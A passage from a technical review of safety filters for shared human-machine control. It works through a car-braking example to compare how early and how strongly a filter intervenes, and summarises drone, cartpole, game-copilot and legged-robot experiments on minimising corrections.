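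### Certifying a predicted path

An ordinary barrier condition is also short-sighted because it tests how one input changes the safety margin at the present state, without predicting where the machine will be in three seconds. *Predicted-Flow Control Barrier Functions for Real-Time Safe Optimal Control* (Safari and Hoagg, 2026) applies the condition to a whole predicted path instead.

Their controller stores a plan as a few numbers, such as the inputs at evenly spaced times, with straight lines between them. It uses this plan and the present state to predict the machine's path over a fixed time T. Two quantities replace h. The first is the smallest safety margin along this path. The second is how far inside a backup set the path ends, a smaller region in which the designers already know how to keep the machine. One small optimisation chooses the present input and the rate at which the plan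 changes so that neither quantity can become negative.

Input limits could leave this problem without a solution, so Safari and Hoagg let the controller shorten the prediction when necessary. In the worst case, the prediction could shrink to nothing and leave only a backup controller. Their second paper, *Predicted-Flow Control Barrier Functions for Non-Control-Affine Systems* (2026), avoids this by keeping the prediction at full length and changing the plan smoothly into the backup control when the conditions require it.

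Both versions minimise an objective that describes a task, such as reaching a goal with little effort, and does not include human commands. The look-ahead therefore improves the safety test and the performance of a robot that drives itself, but it does not by itself reduce the corrections a person receives. The objective can be any smooth function of the predicted states and inputs, so a designer could replace it with the squared difference from the commands a person is likely to give. The controller would then be a whole-trajectory filter with a path-wide safety certificate, but it would need a prediction of those commands.

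### Assistance that is always on

Wu, Zhao and Yu (2025), in *Shared Control for Vehicle Lane-Changing with Uncertain Driver Behaviors*, count the automation's contribution over a whole manoeuvre from the start. In their simulations a driver wants to move into a gap between two cars in the next lane. The driver controls the throttle and brake, and the automation adds an acceleration of its own. Its purpose is to stop small changes in the leading car's speed from growing as they pass back to the car behind the gap. The design guarantees, on average over the driver's possible behaviour, that

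∫ v_F² dt + β² ∫ u_A² dt ≤ g² ∫ v_L² dt

where v_L and v_F are the speed fluctuations of the leading and following cars, u_A is the added acceleration, and g is a constant that the design tries to keep small. The weight β sets the price of automated effort. A larger β gives a gentler system that damps the fluctuations less. Wu and colleagues suggest large values for cautious drivers and dense traffic.

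This differs from a safety filter in two ways. The inequality limits fluctuations but doesn't forbid any state, so it cannot rule out a collision. The automation also has no threshold below which it leaves the driver alone, so it adds some input whenever the cars are away from their steady speeds and gaps. Adding up squared corrections favours this behaviour because many tiny corrections produce a smaller total than one moderate one. A hard barrier and a condition for leaving safe commands unchanged keep a whole-trajectory filter from becoming permanent assistance.

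### Forecasting the person

All of these sums depend on future commands. When a program issues the commands, a designer can run a copy of it to predict them. Oh and colleagues describe a related approach for robots that move among people. The robot's planner predicts what its safety filter will do and chooses a route that avoids abrupt overrides. Oh and colleagues found few comparable methods for machines that a person steers. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues say that their simulated forecast doesn't suit human teleoperation, because nobody can query a person for the commands they would give in states that haven't occurred.

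The learned filter has the same difficulty, although it makes no explicit forecast while running, because V∗ is the cost-to-go for one κ. A driver who brakes early and a driver who brakes late need different corrections from the same state, so they have different cost-to-go functions. The same driver may have one function when they intend to turn off and another when they intend to drive on. A filter trained on the wrong κ still keeps the car safe, but its preventive corrections suit a different way of driving.

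**Holding the present command.** The simplest substitute is to assume that the person will keep doing what they are doing now. This is a good guess over a tenth of a second but often wrong over several seconds. For example, a driver approaching a corner with a foot on the throttle will usually lift it.

In *Parallel Autonomy in Automated Vehicles*, Schwarting, Alonso-Mora and colleagues plan about nine seconds ahead without predicting the driver's later commands. They compare the whole plan with the driver's present steering and acceleration, but give this comparison less weight further into the plan. There, another term in the objective takes over, which rewards progress along the road, smoothness and staying near the middle of the lane. The distant part of the plan therefore follows the designers' idea of good driving. This is a sensible guess about what most drivers want on most roads,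 but it is wrong for a driver who means to stop at the roadside.

Broad, Murphey and Argall (2019), in *Highly Parallelized Data-driven MPC for Minimal Intervention Shared Control*, hold commands constant for a different purpose. Their program lays a grid over all possible inputs and simulates each input on the grid as if the person held it for the whole prediction. It discards those that lead to an unsafe state and applies the remaining input closest to the person's. This is a stepwise filter, since it minimises only the present deviation. It needs no model of the user, and Broad and colleagues chose it for people who may have no goal to predict, such as someone who wants to wander about in a powered leg brace.

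Their safety test assumes that the person holds the same command throughout the prediction, which can lead to two kinds of error. The test may reject a command that would be safe if the person released it in time, so the filter acts early for every user. In a passage that requires a left turn and then a right turn, for example, every constant command may cause a collision even though an easy path exists. The test can also pass a command that ends the prediction just short of a wall at full speed, because it doesn't require the path to end in a state from which the machine can stay safe.

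A filter can predict the person's commands with a **driver model**, a formula with a few parameters. Unlike a prediction that holds the current command constant, the model can react to the situation. *Shared Linear Quadratic Regulation Control* (2019) treats the person as a fixed linear rule that turns what they observe into a command. The rule's coefficients are unknown to the automation, which learns from data how to minimise its intervention over an unlimited future. The mathematics requires that the person's rule can stabilise the machine without help. A competent operator may ordinarily meet this requirement, but a panicking one doesn't, and safety filters exist partly to handle panic. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tried similar approximations, including a linear rule fitted by regression, and found that they worked about as well as direct simulation. However, the commands they approximated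 came from automatic controllers, whereas a human operator can change their mind.

Wu and colleagues model a driver who switches at random between two modes, one for low and one for high task difficulty. In the first mode the driver reacts more to the difference between the car's speed and the desired speed, and in the second more to the speed of the car in front. The time gap to that car determines the mode, and with their parameters difficulty counts as high when the gap is less than about 1.6 seconds. They estimated the switching rates from lane changes during 15 minutes of evening traffic on 500 metres of a Californian motorway. The low-difficulty mode lasts 22 seconds on average and the high-difficulty mode 9 seconds.

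The automation can't observe the mode directly, so the model includes errors in recognising it. In the main simulations, the automation misidentified 5 per cent of the switches and also changed its estimate for no reason about once every 50 seconds. Accounting for these errors in the guarantee is an advance over assuming a known driver. But the guarantee covers only drivers in one of the two modes, which excludes a driver looking at a phone. The drivers were also recorded without this assistance, and people may drive differently when the car adds its own acceleration.

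A designer can check how much a controller's performance depends on the driver model. *Diffusion-Residual Model Predictive Steering Control for Vehicle Stabilization* (2026) describes a controller that adds a steering angle to the driver's, and notes that its performance may depend on how the driver is modeled. The tests therefore use two driver models, a simple path-tracking formula and a more elaborate model from a commercial vehicle simulator. Both follow a given route, so similar results with both would be little evidence of how the controller performs when a driver has chosen a different route.

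The third substitute is **a learned policy**, a predictor trained on recordings of people. It needs no formula for human behaviour and can produce several possible futures with probabilities. *A Shared Control Framework for Mobile Robots with Planning-Level Intention Prediction* (2025) argues for predicting what an operator intends because earlier systems improved safety and reduced effort but could give only limited help suited to the task. *Robot Trajectron* (2024) predicts the motion of a remotely operated robot arm and uses this to guide it towards a nearby object. Its predictor did better than an established method that infers a goal from past movement in the hard case, where the operator changes their mind on the way.

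These systems use forecasts to help people reach goals, not to reduce corrections. A filter that used such forecasts would face the objection Chaubey and colleagues raised against goal-based assistance, that it can hold people to a plan they have dropped. Another difficulty is that recordings contain few near-accidents, the situations in which the filter most needs to know what the driver will do. Once the filter is running, its corrections also put the car in states, and drivers in moods, that the recordings don't contain.

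One response is to estimate how reliable the prediction is. *CARPAL* (2020) forecasts a driver's possible trajectories and estimates how useful the forecast will be for the decision, and the car intervenes only if the balance between safety and the driver's intentions favours it. In the multi-step objective, a designer can similarly lower the weights w(j) where the forecast is poor. If all the later weights are zero, the filter becomes an ordinary stepwise filter.

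Some forecast errors are worse than others. If the forecast wrongly predicts that the driver will brake, the filter passes the present command and later makes roughly the correction that a stepwise filter would have made. If it wrongly predicts that the driver will keep going, the filter corrects a driver who would have braked anyway. Predicting the wrong direction can be worse still, because a filter that nudges the car to the left of an obstacle when the driver is about to steer right creates the conflict it was meant to avoid. An early correction is therefore worthwhile only if the driver is likely enough to keep going, and the likelihood required depends on how much larger the late correction would be.

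## A worked case: a driver heading for a wall

We can calculate how much larger the late correction is for a car heading straight for a wall. The car is travelling at 10 metres per second, the wall is 50 metres ahead, and the brakes can slow the car by at most 5 m/s². Without a filter, the car would hit the wall at full speed after five seconds. The driver commands zero acceleration throughout, so the correction is the braking that the filter applies.

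The car is a point that moves along a line without friction. Its brakes respond at once, the filter receives the exact speed and distance, and coming to rest against the wall counts as safe. Control theorists call this model the double integrator, because integrating the input twice gives the position. *Optimal control of the double integrator with minimum total variation* (2019) also uses it to represent a car. The braking b varies continuously, so the total size of the corrections is ∫ b dt and the total of their squared sizes is ∫ b² dt.

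Again, a stepwise filter that tests only the car's next position acts too late. At ten steps a second, it lets 50 commands in a row through. Stopping within the next step would then take a deceleration of 100 m/s², twenty times what the brakes can deliver.

A last-moment filter, like the one in the racing study by Oh and colleagues, instead keeps the car within the viability kernel. At this speed the kernel's edge lies at the stopping distance, 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres from the wall. The filter doesn't intervene for four seconds, then brakes at 5 m/s² for two. The sizes of its corrections add up to 10 and their squares to 50.

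The gentlest constant braking that stops the car within 50 metres is 10²/(2 × 50) = 1 m/s². It lasts ten seconds, and over that time the braking and its square each add up to 10. No safe plan has a lower peak, because stopping within 50 metres requires braking that averages at least 1 m/s² over the distance covered.

### The smallest sum of squares

Uniform braking comes close to minimizing the sum of squares, but braking harder at the start does slightly better. Slowing the car early shortens its travel more than slowing it by the same amount later, because the lower speed lasts longer.

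To find the minimum, consider where the car is at some time T. Without braking it would have travelled 10T metres. Braking of size b for a short time dt, applied at time t, lowers the speed by b dt, and by time T this has shortened the journey by b(T − t) dt. The car has not passed the wall at time T only if

∫ b(t)(T − t) dt ≥ 10T − 50, integrating from 0 to T

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that the square of the integral of a product is at most the product of the integrals of the two squares. Here it gives, for any T above 5 seconds,

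(10T − 50)² ≤ ∫ b² dt × ∫ (T − t)² dt = ∫ b² dt × T³/3

Every safe plan therefore has a sum of squares of at least 3(10T − 50)²/T³. This lower bound is highest at T = 15, where it equals 30,000/3,375, or 8.89. A plan can reach it only if its braking is proportional to 15 − t. Since the car starts at 10 metres per second and ends at rest, the plan must be

b = (4/45)(15 − t) and v = (2/45)(15 − t)²

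The braking starts at 1.33 m/s² and falls steadily to zero over 15 seconds. The car travels exactly 50 metres in that time and comes to rest at the wall.

*A Primal--Dual Penalty Algorithm and Optimal Control of the Double Integrator* (2026) gives the best plan for a fixed stopping time T, in which braking always changes linearly with time. Here it starts at 40/T − 300/T² and ends at 300/T² − 20/T. For T = 10 both values are 1, so uniform braking is the best way to stop in exactly ten seconds. Extending the time to T = 20 makes braking start at 1.25 and end at −0.25. This lowers the sum of squares to 8.75, below the supposed minimum, but the car overshoots the wall by 1.85 metres and then reverses back to it.

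*State-constrained optimal control with the theory of functional connections* (2026) proves the general result for the Bryson–Denham problem, a classic test case in which a mass sets out at unit speed and must return at unit speed one unit of time later, without passing a barrier. If the barrier is close, the mass brakes to rest at it, waits, and goes back. The first part of this journey is the wall example in other units. Without the barrier, the sum of squares keeps falling as the time allowed for braking grows, but once that time is slightly longer than the best time, the plan with the smaller sum passes through the barrier. A program that checks only where the car starts and stops would choose such a plan.

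A filter can follow the least-squares plan without a clock by braking at 2v²/(3d), where d is the remaining distance. From speed v and distance d, the rest of the plan has a sum of squares of 4v³/(9d), as long as the brakes are strong enough to carry it out. This is the optimal intervention cost-to-go that Autenrieb and colleagues approximate with a neural network, written as a formula for one simple case. It shows how the cost of waiting builds up while the driver holds 10 metres per second:

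| Distance left | Smallest possible sum of squares from there |
|---|---|
| 50 m | 8.9 |
| 40 m | 11.1 |
| 30 m | 14.8 |
| 20 m | 22.2 |
| 10 m | 50 |

The last figure comes from full braking, the only safe choice left at 10 metres. A filter that leaves the driver alone for the first two seconds, or 20 metres, adds only about 6 to the total, but waiting another two seconds adds about 35 more.

### Barrier rules for the same wall

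Barrier filters can begin anywhere between these extremes. Moon, Orosz and Fathy (2026), in *Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control*, use a wall example of their own, in which the barrier limits the speed of approach to

v ≤ γd

Here γ is a rate per second, not a share of the margin per step. A filter that enforces only this rule does not intervene until d = v/γ, and then keeps the speed exactly at the limit. Speed and distance then fall in proportion, and the braking is γv. For a car that starts at 10 metres per second, the sum of squares is 50γ.

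With γ = 0.5, the correction begins 20 metres from the wall and peaks at 5 m/s², with a sum of squares of 25. With γ = 0.2, it begins at once, 50 metres out, and peaks at 2 m/s², with a sum of squares of 10. The brakes are too weak for any γ above 0.5. At γ = 1, the filter would begin at 10 metres, like the last-moment filter, but would need 10 m/s². The guarantee also requires the car to start within the speed limit, which rules out values below 0.2. In a simulation by Moon and colleagues, an object that started 4 metres from the wall at 25 metres per second hit it, even though their model put no limit on braking.

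This simple rule makes the braking jump from zero to its peak. The full method that Moon and colleagues describe adds a second rate, which also restricts how quickly the car may approach the speed limit. The required braking becomes

b ≥ (γ₁ + γ₂)v − γ₁γ₂d

With both rates at 0.5, the correction begins 40 metres from the wall, rises smoothly from zero to 1.84 m/s² over two seconds, and then fades. Its sum of squares is 12.5, which is 41 per cent above the minimum. The filter comes this close to the minimum even though it minimises only the current correction.

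| Filter or plan | Correction begins | Duration | Peak (m/s²) | Sum of sizes | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-moment braking | 10 m out | 2 s | 5 | 10 | 50 |
| Barrier, γ = 0.5 | 20 m out | 9 s | 5 | 10 | 25 |
| Barrier, two rates of 0.5 | 40 m out | 13 s | 1.84 | 10 | 12.5 |
| Barrier, γ = 0.2 | 50 m out | 23 s | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Uniform early braking | 50 m out | 10 s | 1 | 10 | 10 |
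| Least-squares plan | 50 m out | 15 s | 1.33 | 10 | 8.9 |

(The barrier corrections fade without quite ending, so their durations run until the speed drops below 0.1 metres per second.)

The sum of sizes is the same in every row because every correction is braking, and braking added up over time equals the speed lost, which is 10 metres per second in each case. The other measures differ between rows. Last-moment braking has the shortest duration, uniform braking the lowest peak, and the least-squares plan the smallest sum of squares. Starting earlier doesn't improve every measure. The barrier filter with γ = 0.5 begins twice as far from the wall as the last-moment filter and has half its sum of squares, but its peak is no lower and its correction lasts more than four times as long.

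Total variation, the objective in the 2019 paper on the double integrator, adds up every rise and fall of the input. Each correction in the table rises once and falls once, so its total variation is twice its peak. Uniform braking is best on this measure too, with a total variation of 2, compared with 10 for the last-moment filter.

The gap grows with the amount of warning the filter has. The ratio of the last-moment filter's sum of squares to the minimum is 9/8 times the number of stopping distances between the car and the wall, provided the brakes can carry out the least-squares plan. Here the wall is five stopping distances away, so the ratio is 5.6. Better brakes increase the ratio. With brakes of 10 m/s², the last-moment filter would start braking 5 metres from the wall and its sum of squares would double to 100, while the least-squares plan would stay the same.

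### Maximum hands-off control

Control theorists have studied late, short action as a goal in itself. In *Maximum Hands-Off Control*, Nagahara, Quevedo and Nešić (2014) look for the input that stays at exactly zero for as long as possible while still bringing a system to its target by a set time. Their examples include a car engine that shuts down at a standstill, a coasting train, and a controller that leaves a wireless channel free. If the input is a filter's correction, the same goal means interfering for the shortest possible time.

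The problem has a solution only if the input is limited. Without a limit, a filter could always brake twice as hard for half as long. The duration would shrink towards zero, but the sum of squares would double each time.

Nagahara and colleagues treat duration as the L⁰ "norm" of the input, the sum of sizes as the L¹ norm and the sum of squares as the square of the L² norm. Duration is hard to minimise directly because the tiniest correction counts as much as a full one. They prove that, under a condition called normality, minimising the sum of sizes gives the same solutions as minimising duration. At any moment, those solutions apply full force in one direction or the other, or no force at all. On a normal problem, a whole-trajectory filter that minimises the sum of sizes would therefore act in short bursts, while one that minimises the sum of squares would spread its correction out.

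The wall example isn't normal in the control-theory sense. *Maximum Hands-off Control without Normality Assumption* (Ikeda and Nagahara, 2015) shows that, for a double integrator starting from points like this one, every plan that only brakes, stays within the limit and stops at the target on time has the same, minimal sum of sizes. One of these plans, the hands-off plan, also brakes for the shortest time. For a car at 10 metres per second, 50 metres away, with brakes of 5 m/s², the paper's formula gives full braking from 4 to 6 seconds, exactly as the last-moment filter does. In the paper's own example, with unit speed, unit distance and a unit limit, the hands-off plan braked for one second, but minimising the sum of sizes numerically gave a plan that braked for much longer.

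A whole-trajectory filter that minimised the sum of sizes would therefore rank waiting and braking equally, and its behaviour would depend on how its program breaks ties. For such cases, *Sparsity in control problems* (Ballotta, Joseph and colleagues, 2026) recommends replacing the size with a function that grows more slowly as the correction gets larger. One choice is b − b²/(2α) for corrections up to α. With α = 5, the total is 5 for last-moment braking, 9 for uniform braking and 9.1 for the least-squares plan. This reverses the sum-of-squares order because the function subtracts the squares. Ballotta and colleagues also warn that a controller that replans repeatedly may not act in short bursts, even if each of its plans calls for them.

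Nagahara and colleagues also tried minimizing a weighted sum of sizes and squares. On a normal problem, this gives a smooth compromise between short bursts and spread-out control. But in the wall example, any positive weight on the squares selects the least-squares plan, because the sizes add up to 10 under every plan in the table and no safe plan can have a smaller total.

A compromise has to weigh the sum of squares against the duration of correction. Suppose each second of correction, however slight, adds a penalty of ρ to the sum of squares. Last-moment braking then totals 50 + 2ρ and uniform braking 10 + 10ρ, and the two are equal at ρ = 5. Last-moment braking is better only if ρ is greater than 5, which means the penalty for each second of correction is larger than the squared term for one second of braking at about 2.2 m/s².

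### A driver who may brake unaided

So far the driver has been certain to hit the wall. Suppose instead that the driver brakes in time with probability q and otherwise keeps the same speed. The last-moment filter makes no correction when the driver brakes, so its expected sum of squares is 50(1 − q).

The early filter corrects drivers who would have braked as well as those who would not. A driver who feels the car slowing may leave the rest of the braking to the filter, and then the sum of squares is the full 10 for both kinds of driver. In that case, early braking has the lower expected sum of squares only if 10 < 50(1 − q), or q < 0.8.

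The early filter does better if it gives way. Suppose the drivers who brake start after three seconds, and the filter then withdraws. It has spent 3 on them and spends 10 on the others, so it has the lower expected total if

3q + 10(1 − q) < 50(1 − q)

This holds for q below 40/43, or about 0.93. The least-squares plan has a lower threshold, about 0.90, because it brakes hardest in the first few seconds and has already accumulated 4.3 when the driver takes over. It is the best plan only if the driver is certain not to brake.

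A filter could also wait three seconds to see whether the driver brakes. If the driver doesn't, the car is 20 metres from the wall at full speed, and the least-squares plan from there has a sum of squares of 22.2 and peak braking of 3.3 m/s². The table gives the expected sum of squares for each approach.

| Probability that the driver brakes | Last-moment | Uniform, never withdraws | Uniform, withdraws at 3 s | Waits 3 s, then least-squares |
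|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 10 | 10 | 22.2 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 10 | 6.5 | 11.1 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 10 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 10 | 3.7 | 2.2 |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 10 | 3.1 | 0.2 |

In every row, waiting three seconds beats waiting until the last moment, and above a probability of about 0.8 it also beats braking from the start. The advantage comes from knowing when drivers brake. If some drivers start braking half a second later, the filter will correct them unnecessarily.

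The rule for starting also has to account for braking that is already adequate. The barrier filter with γ = 0.5 begins at the same place, 20 metres out, but requires 5 m/s² there. A driver who starts braking there needs only 2.5 m/s² to stop at the wall. If the driver holds that rate, the filter still adds braking for about 1.4 seconds, with a sum of squares of 2.4, although the driver would have stopped safely without it.

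Measured by the sum of sizes, the last-moment filter's expected total is 10(1 − q). The early filter's is 10 if it never withdraws and 10 − 7q if it withdraws after three seconds. The last-moment filter therefore has the lower expected total for every q above zero, because correcting early has no benefit on this measure to offset the unnecessary corrections.

With less warning, early action also becomes harder to justify when deviations are squared. For uniform braking that is never withdrawn, the break-even probability is one minus the stopping distance divided by the distance to the wall. This is 0.8 at five stopping distances from the wall and 0.5 at two.

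An attentive driver on an ordinary road brakes for far more than 93 walls in 100. Braking from 50 metres out for every driver would therefore increase the expected sum of squares, even if the filter withdrew promptly. It makes sense once something suggests that this driver won't brake, such as closed eyes or the fact that the usual moment for braking has passed.

These calculations also assume that the driver's command doesn't change in response to the filter. Suppose instead that the driver tries to hold 10 metres per second by commanding an extra 0.5 m/s² for every metre per second lost. The filter must then cancel this throttle as well as brake. Over the first ten seconds, the squares add up to about 217 with last-moment braking and 143 with uniform braking, so the ratio falls from 5 to 1.5. The sums of sizes are again equal, at 35. After ten seconds, both filters have to keep cancelling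 the throttle.

Assuming perfect brakes favours the last-moment filter. If the brakes took 0.2 seconds to respond, the car would travel another 2 metres at full speed, leaving only 8 metres to stop, and would hit the wall at about 4.5 m/s. With uniform braking, the same delay would raise the required deceleration from 1 to 1.04 m/s².

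## Simulations and robot experiments with automatic controllers

In the example of the car and the wall, early braking lowered the sum of squares from 50 to about 9. But that car moved along a line, and its driver never changed the command. Robots and detailed simulations are a harder test because their controllers react to where the machine has gone, their models contain errors, and the filter has to finish its calculation before the next command arrives.

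### Counting one correction or ten

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues compared their multi-step filter with the standard predictive filter, which minimises only the next correction. Both enforced the same constraints, so any difference between them came from the objective. The simulations used a cartpole, which is a cart on a track with a hinged pole. The controller had to move the cart a metre to each side every five seconds while the pole stayed within 9.2 degrees of upright. One controller was a conventional design, and two others came from reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error to earn a numerical reward.

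With the multi-step filter, the rate of change of the input was up to 73 per cent lower, the peak correction up to 52 per cent smaller and the total correction up to 25 per cent smaller. The total correction is the square root of the summed squares, so a 25 per cent reduction in it means the sum of squares fell by about 44 per cent. The standard filter chattered even though its model of the cartpole was almost exact, so a better model would not have stopped the chattering.

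These figures come from difficult starting states. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues kept a starting state only if the controller alone would violate the limits at least five times from there and the standard filter could prevent these violations. When a controller seldom comes near a limit, either filter has little to correct, so the saving is small in absolute terms.

A small Crazyflie quadrotor also flew five times with each filter. Its controller was meant to follow a path that swung 1.5 metres to either side, twice as far as the filters allowed. Each flight lasted 497 steps, or about 20 seconds. The controller's command was a target position, so the corrections are in metres.

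| Filter | Rate of change of the input | Total correction | Peak correction | Corrected steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.59 | – | – | – |
| Counts 1 correction (standard) | 30.26 | 2.96 | 0.46 | 76 |
| Counts 2 corrections | 23.21 | 2.89 | 0.45 | 81 |
| Counts 5 corrections | 13.69 | 2.51 | 0.42 | 175 |
| Counts 10 corrections | 6.18 | 2.03 | 0.30 | 194 |
| Counts 1, penalises input changes | 15.86 | 2.67 | 0.44 | 299 |

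(The total is again the square root of the summed squares. A step counts as corrected if the correction was at least 10 per cent of the applied input.)

The squared totals are about 8.8 for the standard filter and 4.1 for the ten-step filter, a reduction of 53 per cent. Near the boundary, the drone's back-and-forth motion shrank from 16.3 to 3.6 centimetres. However, the ten-step filter made corrections more often, on 39 per cent of steps instead of 15 per cent. These corrections were smaller, typically about 15 centimetres compared with 34 for the standard filter.

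The summed size of the corrections could have been larger or smaller with the ten-step filter than with the standard one. The published averages are compatible with totals of roughly 19 to 26 metres for the standard filter and 14 to 28 metres for the ten-step filter. If intrusiveness is proportional to size, so that a 30-centimetre correction is twice as bad as a 15-centimetre one, this experiment doesn't show which filter was less intrusive.

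Counting two corrections, or 0.08 seconds of flight, changed very little. Most of the fall in the peak came between counting five corrections and counting ten, and the number of corrected steps rose by only 19 over that range. Ten was the full length of the plan, so a longer plan might have done better.

The filter with a penalty on input changes was worse than the ten-step filter on every measure in the table. In the simulations, its motion was about as smooth as the multi-step filter's, but it made larger corrections and up to three times as many. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also had the cartpole follow a fast path that was safe throughout. The standard and multi-step filters did not change the controller's inputs, while the filter with the penalty moved the cart well away from its path.

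Looking further ahead took more computation. In the simulations, solving the problem took about 7 per cent longer when the filter counted two corrections, 22 per cent longer with five and 60 per cent longer with ten. The penalty on input changes added 45 per cent.

### An early correction five metres from the obstacle

Autenrieb and colleagues tested their learned cost-to-go on the simulated quadrotor from 100 starting points not used in training. The drone's controller steers it straight towards a goal about 14 metres away, and two spheres block the direct route. Every filter enforced the same barrier condition, so here too the filters differed only in their objective.

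They tested four filters: the stepwise filter, the learned filter, a predictive filter that took 15 corrections (2.25 seconds of flight) into account, and a filter that followed Alipour Shahraki and Lessard in using the task's cost-to-go as if there were no obstacles. The last is labelled "Hamiltonian-based" in the table, after the function it minimises.

| Filter | Mean sum of squares, 100 starts | Sum of squares, illustrated run | Peak correction in that run (m/s²) | Smallest clearance in that run (cm) | Mean and longest time per step (ms) |
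|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise barrier | 200.5 | 218.0 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 0.3 and 7 |
| Hamiltonian-based | 188.8 | 209.8 | 3.6 | 6.2 | 0.5 and 11 |
| Learned cost-to-go | 101.3 | 93.6 | 3.3 | 21.7 | 3.3 and 38 |
| Predictive, 15 steps | 83.8 | 85.5 | 2.5 | 22.2 | 25 and 81 |

In the illustrated run, the drone starts at rest about five metres from the surface of the first sphere, and its controller commands the full forward acceleration of 3.2 metres per second squared. The stepwise filter passes this command, which is still permissible, while the learned filter makes its preventive correction of 0.85 metres per second squared (a squared size of 0.72). Over a step of 0.15 seconds, this correction changes the drone's velocity by only 13 centimetres per second.

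This one correction saved about 2 by the network's estimate, out of 124 saved over the whole run. The rest came from many later choices of the same kind.

In this run, the learned filter recovered 87 per cent of the saving achieved by the best trajectory found offline (total 74.4), and the predictive filter recovered 92 per cent. The Hamiltonian-based filter, which anticipated the task but not the obstacles, recovered only 6 per cent.

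The learned filter reduced the drone's repeated medium-sized corrections much more than its largest one, so a passenger who minds a single hard jolt would have noticed a smaller improvement than the total suggests. The predictive filter reduced the largest correction more, to a third below the stepwise filter's.

The predictive filter also needed about eight times as much computation as the learned filter. Each step in this simulation lasts 150 milliseconds, so every filter finished in time. The Crazyflie receives 25 commands a second, which would leave only 40 milliseconds for each calculation. The learned filter's slowest calculation would just have fit within that limit, but the predictive filter's would have taken twice the limit.

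The learned filter had a lower total than the stepwise filter from every starting point, and networks trained from three different random initialisations reduced the mean by 49 to 51 per cent. The bound that a designer can compute after a run proved an improvement in 299 of the 300 runs, even though the network's estimates were sometimes very inaccurate. For one starting point, the estimate differed by more than 20 from the best total found offline.

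All of these runs used the same barrier setting, which let each step use up a fifth of the safety margin. In the wall example, a gentler barrier rule without any forecast came within 41 per cent of the smallest sum of squares. Tuning the barrier for small totals might have closed part of the gap here too. The experiment shows what the better objective adds at one setting, but it does not compare that objective with the best possible stepwise filter.

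The reduction was about half on both the real and simulated drones, which is partly a coincidence. For the car, the ratio between the late and early totals grew with the distance at which the filter could start. Different obstacles, speeds or brakes would give different figures.

### A limit on the number of interventions

A designer may instead want the machine to take over as seldom as possible, however much it changes the pilot's command when it does. In *On Optimizing Interventions in Shared Autonomy*, Tan, Koleczek and colleagues (2021) trained programs with this aim for a lunar landing game and the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* A "copilot" receives the state of the game and the pilot's command, and either passes the command on or replaces it. Every replaced command counts as one intervention, so a takeover that lasts ten steps counts ten times. This count measures duration, as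 in the wall example.

Tan and colleagues tried a hard limit and a soft one. Under the hard limit, the copilot has a fixed budget of interventions for each game and must accept every command once it has spent them. Under the soft limit, each intervention subtracts a penalty λ from the copilot's reward:

reward = game score − λ × number of interventions

In a third version, the designer names an acceptable share of interventions, such as 10 per cent, and the training procedure adjusts λ.

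The pilots were programs with typical faults. In the landing game, one did nothing, one repeated its last command 80 per cent of the time, one acted at random a quarter of the time, and one only steered sideways towards the landing site. The Mario pilot also made random errors. Tan and colleagues trained ten copilots for each setting and tested each in 100 games.

The baseline was an earlier method by Reddy, Dragan and Levine, which chooses the command most similar to the pilot's among those whose expected score is close enough to the best. This resembles a stepwise filter, with a minimum score in place of a safety constraint. In almost every case, the copilot with a fixed penalty reached the same score with fewer interventions. In Mario, it came close to the best possible score while replacing 21 per cent of the commands.

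The budget worked badly for the pilot that repeated its commands. That pilot took much longer to land, so the copilot ran out of interventions while the lander still needed help. This is a serious defect in a safety system, because the last intervention may be the one that prevents the crash. The version with an adjustable penalty, by contrast, intervened often even when the designer asked for a share of zero, because intervening raised the score by more than the penalty lowered it.

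A small grid world shows the effect of the penalty. A simulated person walks past water towards a goal and sometimes slips sideways. Reaching the goal earns 10 points, and entering the water loses 10. With no penalty, the copilot redirects the person wherever a better step exists. With a penalty of 3, it intervenes only when the person is about to step into the water.

A program that looks ahead over a whole game can learn to behave like a last-moment filter. Its objective penalises a small correction as much as a complete reversal, so it does not favour small corrections. Nagahara and colleagues reached a similar result mathematically when they minimised the time a control is active. The Crazyflie experiment is consistent with this, since the filter with the smallest total squared correction made corrections at more than twice as many steps as the standard one.

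*Shared Autonomy with IDA* (2024) replaces the cap on interventions with a comparison between the pilot's action and the copilot's. Its program estimates the value of each action without assuming a particular goal, and the copilot takes over only when its own action has the higher value. This avoids the problem of using up a fixed number of interventions. But the comparison concerns success at the task, so it doesn't predict how much correction will follow.

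### Walking robots and a wheeled loader

Recent papers on filters for walking robots report how much the filters intervene, but few of their experiments isolate the effect of the objective as cleanly as the drone experiments did. *Shield-Loco* (Shirwatkar, Sanokowski and colleagues, 2026) presents a predictive filter that corrects where a four-legged robot puts its feet. The filter simulates the planned footsteps with a full physics model and changes them only if it predicts a collision. In that case, it tests 512 variations at a time to find a better sequence.

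In a simulated space full of small obstacles, the best version deviated from the planned footsteps by 0.0086 on the researchers' scale. A barrier filter and a filter based on a safety value function both deviated more and hit more obstacles, but they used a much simpler model of the robot, which may explain the difference.

Varying the length of the plan is a fairer test of looking ahead, and the results were mixed:

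| Search method | Deviation with 4 footsteps | Deviation with 6 footsteps | Deviation with 8 footsteps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average of all samples | 0.024 | 0.028 | 0.031 |
| Average of the best samples | 0.022 | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| Parallel searches that exchange results | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.006 |

Only the parallel searches improved steadily with a longer plan, but their computing time rose from 230 to 797 milliseconds, and the robot touched obstacles in about 40 time steps instead of 31. Shirwatkar and colleagues explain that the robot keeps walking while the filter calculates, so a plan that takes too long to compute is out of date by the time it is ready. On the real robot, a plan of eight footsteps again deviated less than one of six, but took about 400 milliseconds to compute instead of 200.

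This filter penalises collisions heavily but doesn't guarantee that the robot will avoid them, and a small deviation is worth little if the robot hits more things. Its search also has no separate term for the deviation it will cause. In contrast, *Layered Safety* (2026) describes a predictive layer that minimises the cumulative deviation from a velocity command over the whole plan, subject to barrier conditions. A lower-level controller then carries out the resulting velocities.

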